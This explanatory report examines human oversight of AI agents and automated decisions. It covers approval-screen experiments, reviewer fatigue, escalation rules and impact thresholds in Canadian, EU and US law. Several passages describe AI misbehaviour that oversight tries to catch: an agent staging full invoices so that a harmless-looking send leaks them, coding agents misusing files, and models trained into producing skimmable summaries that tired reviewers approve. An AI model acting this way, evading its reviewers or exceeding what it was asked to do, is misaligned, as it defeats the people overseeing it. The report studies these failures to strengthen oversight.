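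Doctors may defer to AI less in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients and prepared material for the specialist. Notes by doctors who received this material were almost indistinguishable from notes by those who did not, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. However, no errors were planted in the material, and the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored it entirely.

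### Whether people and AI do better together

Comparing hundreds of experiments can show how often a person improves on a machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, so a *g* of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation.

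People working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended most on which of them was better. When the human was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding the human made the results worse (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

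| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one will often overrule the AI when it is right.

Newer experiments show the same pattern with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents carried out the search and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the entries are probably wrong. But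 such errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier finding by chance.

"The better of the two" is a hard standard to meet. An agency may not know in advance which is better, and picking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever benefited from chance in that experiment. The results also vary widely, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. Most importantly, the majority of these experiments measured overall performance, not how well people caught rare, dangerous mistakes. The experiments give an oversight body good reason to doubt that adding a reviewer will improve accuracy when the machine is already better at the task, but they don't affect the other reasons for human control, such as responsibility.

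Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI did different parts of the work, though this might reflect other features of those experiments. The licensing agency could similarly have the screener check that every required test is in the file and have an official judge whether the tests suit the intended use, so that she adds to the screener's work instead of repeating it.

### Evidence the machine did not supply

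A reviewer can find a mistake only if she has something to compare the output with. The hotline staff had the call and the family's records, but the testers approving commands had little more than a line of code. If the agency's official sees only the screener's summary of an application, she cannot tell what it leaves out.

Reviewers can have the evidence and still miss errors. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, but they also had the suggestion, which may have shaped what they saw. One remedy is for the reviewer to record her own view before seeing the system's recommendation. The official, for example, would decide whether an application looked adequate before opening the screener's assessment. This takes about as long as doing the work unaided, so the agency could not do it for every routine renewal.

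How a system presents the evidence also affects how well reviewers catch errors. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send an auditor only the total amounts of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

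Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different version of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
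| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The volunteers who saw the combined consequence caught about 76% of the forbidden requests, compared with 45% for those who saw only a short description. Most of the improvement came from having more information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the difference between volunteers who saw it and those who saw only the extra information was small enough to be chance. The more detailed screens took about twice as long to review as the short description, so an organisation that supplies the evidence must allow reviewers time to read it.

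The volunteers with more information also refused more legitimate requests. In the formula from the previous section, a reviewer corrects as many mistakes as she introduces when the machine's error rate equals *f* / (*c* + *f*), where *c* is her catch rate and *f* is her rate of wrongful reversals. That is 0.083 / (0.45 + 0.083) with the short description and 0.142 / (0.758 + 0.142) with the consequence stated, both about 16%. If all mistakes count equally, stating the consequence therefore doesn't make human review worthwhile at a lower machine error rate. It is valuable because a missed danger usually does far more harm than a needless refusal.

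### Rare errors and long queues

Even the volunteers with the least information caught 45% of the forbidden requests, more than three times the rate of the testers in the Claude Code study. The two studies differed in their tasks, their participants and how often errors appeared. The volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, half of which were forbidden, while the testers were busy with other work and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

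People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed about 7% of them when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. The case for reviewing a good system is therefore weaker than the formula implies, because the formula uses a fixed catch rate. If the screener's error rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, the official's catch rate would probably fall too.

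Long queues add to the problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an automated guard that sends a human five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because routine requests use up the attention needed for dangerous ones. The paper relies on modelling rather than a study of reviewers, but the Claude Code figures illustrate the point. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous commands. A guard that sends few requests might pass eight of the commands to a fresh reviewer, who would stop 1.4 on average at a catch rate of 17%. A guard that sends everything would pass on all ten, but a tired reviewer with a catch rate of 5% would stop only 0.5 on average.

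Both figures are poor, so reducing the number of requests can't fully solve the problem. An oversight body should measure its reviewers' catch rate at the workload it expects before it sets a rule on what needs their approval.

### Commands, plans and finished work

An organisation can also change what it asks people to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the reviewer the least information. A reviewer who approves a plan instead can see the purpose more clearly and is interrupted less, but the agent may depart from the plan afterwards.

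Reviewing the effects of finished work avoids that weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do; some reports involved both. For example, a routine-looking command to build a program may run a hidden script that reads the user's passwords. Public reports leave out the incidents that approval prevented, so they cannot show what share of errors reviewers catch. They do show how uninformative prompts and blanket approval reinforce each other, since users have little reason to keep reading prompts that reveal nothing.

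Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets the user review all of an agent's changes together before they become permanent. The user sees which files the agent added, altered or deleted, and can reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interruptions and agents succeeded as often as before. It still asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

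The licensing agency could hold back a week's recommendations in the same way and review them together. An official who compared 200 of them might notice that the screener had approved every application with a long test report. She would probably miss this if she read them one at a time. But batch review would delay every licence, and a single bad application could be harder to spot among 200.

### The cost of saying no

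The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. An approval screen creates the same bias if officials can approve with one click but must justify every refusal in writing. Requiring a short reason for both decisions would remove this bias.

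Managers can create a similar bias through targets. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity goals make it rational for officials to rely on the machine. If the agency rewards officials for the number of files they close, those who read carefully lose money or promotion. But a small obstacle need not stop people from overriding the machine when they take the decision seriously. The hotline staff needed a supervisor's permission to override a mandatory label, and they still overrode it in about a third of cases.

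Telling people about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make them review agents' actions closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often did this, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance.

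Awareness of danger probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are also self-reported and come from an unrepresentative sample. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review. A habit of checking concrete effects may therefore be more useful than a general warning.

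### How reviewing can wear reviewers down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI makes reviewers worse at it over time. Reviewers lose practice, as Bainbridge warned, and they also lose track of what the system is doing because they spend long periods watching it when it seldom needs intervention.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger specific to AI systems that learn from human feedback. Tired reviewers may approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If a developer counts those approvals as success and trains the next model on them, that model will produce more such summaries, which people will check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not document an actual case.

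The evidence for long-term decline is mixed. Research found that people had weaker brain connectivity while writing essays with language models, but this is little evidence of whether an experienced official will lose her ability to judge a licence application. Spatola's account of his own experiments is more relevant. People who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time, then missed even obvious errors when it started giving wrong guidance. The fall from 17% to 5% in the Claude Code study concerns attention within one session, not the loss of skill over years.

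People adapted to search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are different, because a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she is expected to authorise. Users of coding agents have adapted partly by ceasing to review. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. But earlier usage data cited by Wu and colleagues showed that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, even as they allowed more automatic approval. Some of them may have become less attentive to approving actions beforehand and more active in stopping them, which Baum and Laux would describe as acting less as gates and more as switches. That could be a sensible change for actions that the user can stop in time, but it offers no protection against an action that does immediate damage.

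Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. Developers would build tools that ask for the reviewer's own judgement first and group related actions together. Organisations that use these tools would enforce breaks, rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work, and reward careful review instead of volume. They would also separate the role of reviewer from the role of anyone who benefits from an approval, and could plant known errors to find out when someone needs a rest or retraining. Breaks, rotation and separate roles have the advantage that they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own tiredness. These remedies come mostly from research on other kinds of automation and human–computer interaction, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people supervising AI agents.

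## When a decision should go to a human

Human reviewers tire, so an oversight body needs a rule for choosing which decisions to escalate to them and a procedure for handling those decisions.

### The escalation procedure

The first step in the procedure is to decide what to suspend. If the screener finds contradictory test results in one application, the licensing agency can hold that application and let the other 999 proceed. If the contradiction comes from how the screener reads a common file format, the agency should hold every application in that format. An AI agent that works in steps must also hold any later step that depends on the doubtful one. Otherwise it might email a company about a licence that no official has approved.

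Some doubtful actions need intervention but not human review. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to intervene: pause the agent, escalate to a human, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back what the agent has already done. For example, a system could let an agent read confidential files and then, without involving a reviewer, bar it from sending anything outside the organisation for the rest of the session. Tallam has tested the software that makes these decisions, but not the whole design with live agents.

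The agency should name the person who receives an escalated case, and a deputy, because officials who share an inbox can each assume that someone else will answer. The right person depends on the question. An engineer can judge whether a test was sound, but a conflict between two licensing rules should go to the officials who write them. A complaint about a refusal should go to someone who took no part in the refusal.

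The recipient also needs to know why the case was sent to her and what will happen if she approves it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear instead of sending long logs. A revised version published in May adds that a request should include useful data such as the action's risk or a confidence score. This advice only partly fits the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which reviewers did better with fuller information and best when the screen also stated the combined consequence. A good request would therefore state the consequence first and make the evidence easy to find.

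Finally, the procedure must specify what happens if nobody answers. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. Engineers call this failing closed. It works when an agent tries to delete a database, but a welfare system that refused every claim its staff hadn't reached would leave people without money. The default should be whichever outcome does less damage while the case waits. The licensing agency could withhold a new licence but let an existing one continue during a delayed renewal. The agency also needs a deadline after which the case passes to the deputy, because it has little reason to answer if the default causes it no trouble.

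### What should trigger escalation

Some triggers for human review are signs that the output may be wrong. The most obvious is low confidence, but a model's confidence is informative only if it is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A screener that overrates long test reports will do so with high confidence, so this trigger will never send applications with padded reports to an official.

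AI systems also tend to be less confident about unusual people. X0PA, a recruitment software company with a case study in the IMDA framework, trains recruiters to expect lower-confidence evaluations of candidates with little recorded history, and to watch for agents that misread unconventional careers. Escalation means a person reviews these candidates, though they may wait longer for an answer.

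Unusual behavior is another sign of error. IMDA's examples are an agent that opens a database outside the scope of its work and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, can ask for approval again when a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier. Checking for unusual behavior cannot catch a mistake that has become routine. It would not have stopped Robodebt, because the mistake, income averaging, was the scheme's normal method, and a correctly calculated debt would have looked unusual.

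Other triggers concern the damage an error would do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact. An organisation needs to consider both, because most emails are harmless even though nobody can unsend them, while a company wrongly refused a licence may go bankrupt before a court reverses the decision. These triggers should therefore be based on the harm that would remain after someone noticed the mistake and repaired what they could.

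A conflict between rules should go to a human even if the system is confident and the stakes are modest. Suppose one rule requires companies to test hiring software on disabled applicants, and another forbids them from collecting health data. If an automated screener chose between the rules, it would be using a power the agency has not delegated to it. An official should resolve the conflict once and publish the answer, so that officials don't have to resolve it again for every hiring tool.

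Of these triggers, only a request from the person affected does not depend on the organisation or its software detecting a problem. The claimant may know something that the records omit, such as that she earned all her income in half the year. But people can make a request only if they know that a decision has been made and how to object. Companies with lawyers will do this more often than benefit claimants, so an agency that relied on requests alone would give companies more attention than claimants, who need it more.

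When an organisation lists the triggers for human review, it also decides, perhaps unintentionally, what happens to actions not on the list. If an agent proceeds unless a trigger fires, dangerous actions that nobody foresaw go ahead without review. Huang and Zhou describe an "approval gate" that first blocks any action matching a list of forbidden ones, then approves any matching a list of safe ones, and sends the rest, including unforeseen actions, to a human. The human gets more requests this way, at least until the list of safe actions is long enough. Approval while the agent runs is already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found it in 15 of 21 agent products.

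### When a review is worth its cost

Triggers are rough substitutes for a calculation. Low confidence and novelty suggest that an error is likely, while irreversibility and size of harm suggest that it would be costly. The calculation itself needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the output is wrong
- *H*, the harm a wrong output would do
- *c*, the reviewer's catch rate
- *R*, the cost of the review, including delay
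- *f*, the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects
- *B*, the cost of each wrongful rejection

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. With a review, some errors still get through, at an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *c*) × *H*. The organisation also pays *R*, and it loses (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* from wrongful rejections. The review therefore reduces the total expected loss only if

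*p* × *c* × *H* > *R* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

The earlier formula for when a reviewer reduces errors is the special case of this one where all mistakes are equally bad and reviewing uses no resources.

Suppose 1% of the screener's recommendations are wrong, each wrong one does $50,000 of harm, a review costs $40, and the official never rejects a sound recommendation. The agency might use the figures for fresh and tired testers in the Claude Code study as her catch rate.

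| | Fresh reviewer (*c* = 17%) | Tired reviewer (*c* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented per file | $85 | $25 |
| Cost of the review | $40 | $40 |
| Net benefit | $45 | −$15 |
| Error rate at which review breaks even | 0.47% | 1.6% |

The same file is worth reviewing in the morning but not at the end of a long day. These catch rates come from people approving computer commands, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence about licensing.

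If each wrongful rejection costs a company $2,000, the fresh reviewer stops being worth using once she rejects more than about 2.3% of sound recommendations. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues rejected at least 8% of legitimate requests, though seeing so many forbidden ones may have made them more suspicious than an official would be.

The formula is most useful when *p* varies from case to case. Suppose the agency can tell that 900 of its 1,000 monthly applications have an error rate of 0.2% and the other 100 have a rate of 8.2%, so the average is still 1%. A fresh reviewer prevents $17 of harm per file in the safer group and $697 in the riskier one. Reviewing all 1,000 files would bring a net benefit of $45,000 a month if the reviewer never tired, but would lose $15,000 with a tired reviewer. Reviewing only the riskier 100 would bring $65,700, so the agency gains from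 leaving the other 900 alone even before it allows for fatigue.

### The reviewer's capacity

Every review can make the next one worse, which the calculation so far ignores because it treats each file separately. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, models this effect. Turan assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An automated guard combining fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalated those that reached a chosen threshold.

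At first Turan assumed that the reviewer would catch every dangerous action the guard sent her. He treated letting through an action that should have been blocked as 50 times worse than a needless escalation. Under these assumptions, the best policy was to escalate almost everything, because the guard could avoid missing dangerous actions only by flagging nearly all the safe ones too.

He then simulated a reviewer who tires. She is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, her capacity. Each further review lowers her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she reaches that minimum at her 65th review.

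| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, safety was highest when the guard escalated fewer than all of the actions to the human reviewer. The last actions it adds to the queue have low risk scores and are mostly harmless, but reviewing them tires the reviewer before she reaches some of the dangerous ones.

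The result depends on the assumption about fatigue, as the paper acknowledges, and on the order of the queue. If the simulated reviewer could take the highest scores first, the low-risk actions would come too late to affect her judgement of the riskier ones, so full escalation would never be less safe. The licensing agency can sort its applications because it receives a month's worth together, but a coding agent's actions can rarely be sorted because they arrive one at a time and somebody has to answer each before the work continues.

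Capacity mattered more than the threshold. With a capacity of 25, moving from full escalation to the safest rate reduced the share of dangerous actions that got through by 15 percentage points, from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity to 50 reduced it by another 20 points. An agency that can afford a second official or shorter shifts may therefore gain more from adding capacity than from tuning its triggers. But even in the best result in the table, more than a fifth of the dangerous actions got through, partly because the guard is weak and the actions are hard. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, unlike the Claude Code testers.

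People may also disagree about which outputs are wrong, so *p* can depend on who is judging. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one concerned with strict compliance. The model labeled 45 actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Three roles played by a model are a poor substitute for three people, but human officials could easily differ as much about how much risk is acceptable. The agency would have to decide that as policy before it could calculate anyone's catch rate.

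### Learning to defer

An organisation can also train a model to decide which cases to hand over, a technique called *learning to defer*. A simple confidence trigger escalates a case whenever the model is unsure. A model that learns to defer also uses records of human decisions to estimate whether a person would do better. Suppose the screener is 70% likely to be right about an application for medical software, and the agency's officials are right about such cases 60% of the time. Escalating would make an error more likely, even though the screener is unsure. If the screener is 90% likely to be right about a hiring tool and the officials are right about such cases 98% of the time, escalating might be worthwhile despite the screener's confidence.

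According to *Oversight Has a Capacity*, most research on when to refer a decision to a human expert assumes that the expert's reliability never changes. A system called FALCON instead models how experts tire. Another, DeCCaF, assigns cases among experts with limited time and takes into account that some mistakes are worse than others.

All such systems need many past cases where the right answer is known, and licensing produces few of them. If the agency refuses an application, it may never learn whether the product would have been safe. The model's estimate of how well the officials decide will also go out of date as they gain experience, leave, or lose practice on the kinds of cases the model no longer sends them.

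### What the formula leaves out

To use the formula, the agency has to estimate *p*, the system's error rate, which is hard when errors are rare. If an auditor checks 300 recommendations at random and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. The fresh reviewer breaks even at 0.47%, so 300 clean checks don't show whether she is worth employing. The agency would need about 640 clean checks to be reasonably confident that the rate is below that level. For a new kind of application, there may be no past cases to check.

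The problem is worse for rare catastrophes. Suppose an error would do $10 billion of harm and has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. A review with a 17% catch rate would prevent $1.70 of expected harm, so the formula would reject the review if it cost $40. If the chance were one in a million, the same review would prevent $1,700 of expected harm, and the formula would approve it. Nobody has enough experience of such events to tell these probabilities apart, so the formula's result depends on a guess. The formula also treats a tiny chance of disaster the same as a small certain loss with equal expected harm, although a society can recover from many small losses and might not recover from one very large one.

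*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) adds that an organisation may mistake a low error rate for low overall risk. If each action has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one such loss in *N* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With a one-in-100,000 chance per action, an agent that takes 100,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. But actions by copies of one model are not independent. A shared fault may stay hidden for a long time and then cause many losses at once, which leaves less opportunity to learn from the first.

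Measuring harm in money also directs reviews towards the rich. At the error and catch rates used above, if a wrong decision would cost a claimant a $300 benefit, a review would be justified only if it cost 51 cents or less, so no official would look at the case. Yet $300 may matter more to the claimant than $50,000 does to a large company. Where the law gives someone a right to human intervention, as the GDPR does for some automated decisions, the agency cannot refuse it because the review costs more than it is likely to save. The agency can still use the formula to choose which other cases officials review.

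### Decisions that always need sign-off

The gaps in the formula are a reason to always require human approval for a fixed list of decisions. Shu and Wei argue that humans should make decisions that would be very hard to reverse. Their examples include using military force, issuing binding legal judgements, selling very large financial holdings and releasing software that spreads by itself. They would also deny AI systems direct control over critical resources such as weapons and privileged passwords, and require outside approval before a system can substantially expand its own powers.

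The advantage of limiting an AI system's authority, according to the paper, is that nobody has to prove that the system is always right. The paper's theorem that these limits keep control with humans adds little to the argument, because it defines control partly as authority to act without anyone reversing the result, and assumes that AI systems lack that authority wherever it matters most. The paper offers no data on whether organisations with such limits are safer.

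Their account of how limits erode is a better reason for the list. Organisations are under constant pressure to cut costs and delays, and a case-by-case calculation is easy to adjust. A manager who wants a shorter queue could revise the estimated error rate from 1% to 0.4%, and the formula would no longer require a review, even one by a fresh official. If the manager instead removed an item from a published list, the change would be visible and an auditor could question it.

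A list of decisions reserved for humans can cover too much. Shu and Wei include the shutdown of critical infrastructure, but electricity grids rely on automatic switches that cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second, before anyone could approve it. The list should therefore exempt protective actions that must be fast. It should also be short, since each item leaves people less attention for the others. The licensing agency could reserve for humans the four powers over delegation and the first licence of any system that can kill or imprison people.

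Putting a decision on the list doesn't make the reviewer better at catching mistakes. If she catches 5% of wrong outputs, she would still approve the other 95%. The agency should therefore spend much more staff time reviewing these few decisions, for example by having two officials judge each case separately.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's guidance comes close to a fixed list. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of 22 January, presents the framework as the first in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying AI agents responsibly. IMDA names four kinds of checkpoint at which organisations should consider requiring human approval:

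- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum price for purchases

IMDA's framework does not list a conflict between rules as a reason to ask for human approval. Its category of irreversible actions is also very broad. An office agent might send 200 messages a day, and a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. An organisation could require approval only for messages that go to a new recipient or contain confidential data.

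Tencent's agent CodeBuddy uses such checkpoints. According to the company's case study in the IMDA framework, the agent can read files without asking. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command, an instruction typed directly to the computer, can become permanent for a project. Lasting permission reduces fatigue from repeated requests, but one careless approval then covers every later use unless the software detects something suspicious. Tencent does not report how many harmful commands its users stop.

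Singapore also hosted an international meeting of AI safety researchers, companies and government bodies in May 2026, where participants put more weight on *graduated autonomy*. Under this approach, an organisation requires fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable, but irreversible actions still need closer oversight, as in the January framework.

Giving an agent more autonomy on the basis of its track record is sensible for frequent actions that people can undo, because the agent builds up a record and its mistakes can be repaired. It is much less convincing for rare, irreversible actions. Filing 10,000 documents correctly is almost no evidence about whether an agent should be allowed to delete the archive, and an organisation cannot safely test that with real deletions.

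## Why impact thresholds misfire

An organisation can correct its own list of decisions that need human approval when the list causes trouble, but legislators need a test that thousands of organisations will apply to systems the legislators have never seen. They often use an impact threshold, a level of possible harm or significance above which extra duties apply, such as human sign-off. Organisations then have a reason to stay below the threshold.

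### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting a system into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The share of the 169 risk points a system receives determines its impact level.

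| Level | Share of points | Expected impact | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to none | The system, without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | The system, without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | High | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A human must make the final decision |

The Government of Canada amended the directive and the questionnaire in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper from November, still states the rule that a human makes the final decision at the top two levels.

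The score depends less on harm than the names of the levels suggest. The 20 questions about impact are worth 52 points, while the 16 about data are worth 55. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and zero elsewhere would have 31% of the points, which is Level II. A real system would also score points elsewhere, but it would need about 34 of them before a human had to make the decision.

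Mitigation can also remove the human from the decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. A system with 95 points would be at Level III (56%), but the discount would cut its score to about 81 points (48%), which is Level II. Good safeguards lower risk, but a human decision is most useful when the other safeguards fail. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so ignorance about a system can lower its level.

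### Europe's list and its exemption

The EU's AI Act lists uses instead of adding up points. Annex III names eight fields, including employment, education, credit, law enforcement and migration, and systems for the listed uses in those fields are high-risk by default. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

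- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal traits such as their performance at work, can never use the exemption. Software that ranks job candidates therefore would not qualify, though software that converts their CVs to a common format might.

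The company that provides the system decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before selling the system, and a national authority can request that document and overrule the company's decision. The European Commission proposed ending the requirement to register exempt systems, but Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the final text kept it in a lighter form.

That text is the 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which describes the delay to the high-risk duties as the Omnibus's most significant change. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, as the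 law firm Paul, Weiss notes, so companies are still waiting for a final explanation of the test.

### American tests

California's privacy regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making on matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. They don't apply if a person understands the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

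Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but repealed and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law, which the governor signed on 14 May, applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that businesses will no longer have to conduct impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the remaining duties concern transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

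In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on the federal government's own use of AI. The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place, including an impact assessment and human oversight. Each agency classifies its own systems, and its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard.

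### Organisations that classify themselves

Under all these rules, the organisation that would bear the duties first judges whether they apply. It usually knows the system best, but it also saves money by rating the impact lower.

Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers still screen those applicants for admissibility, and only officers can refuse anyone. The department rated the system Level II overall, and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only favourable findings.

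*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares this assessment with applicants' posts on Reddit. Applicants wrote about waiting while a job offer ran out or a baby's due date approached, and one reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. The posts are not a representative sample, and staff shortages or policy could have caused the delays. But sorting applications can change who waits, and the department's reasons for the low rating do not address waiting. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, so outsiders have little reasoning to examine.

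Self-classification is less of a problem if someone else can find the systems an organisation leaves out, but this is difficult even within one city government. According to a state audit of New York City's own use of AI, the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they have (City & State, 2026).

### A human on paper

Many of these tests depend on how much the software contributes to a decision. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city's rules limit that phrase to three situations: the employer relies solely on the software's score or ranking, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors.

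Suppose a recruiter weighs a software score and an interview equally when choosing whom to hire. The tests would treat her decision as follows, although the Canadian and US federal rules apply only when a government body is hiring.

| Rules | Required link between software and decision | Would they cover her? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Makes or supports the decision at any point | Yes |
| EU | Use on the high-risk list, unless exempt | Yes, because scoring candidates is profiling |
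| Colorado | Materially influences the decision | Probably |
| US federal agencies | Is a principal basis for the decision | Arguable |
| New York City | Is the only factor, the heaviest factor or one that overrules the others | No |
| California | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | No, if her review is real |

In New York, an employer that gives an automated score 51% of the weight and the interview 49% needs an audit. If it swaps the two weights, it no longer needs one, though it would probably hire nearly the same people. An employer can also claim that recruiters consider the whole file when they actually follow the score, and applicants have no way to check.

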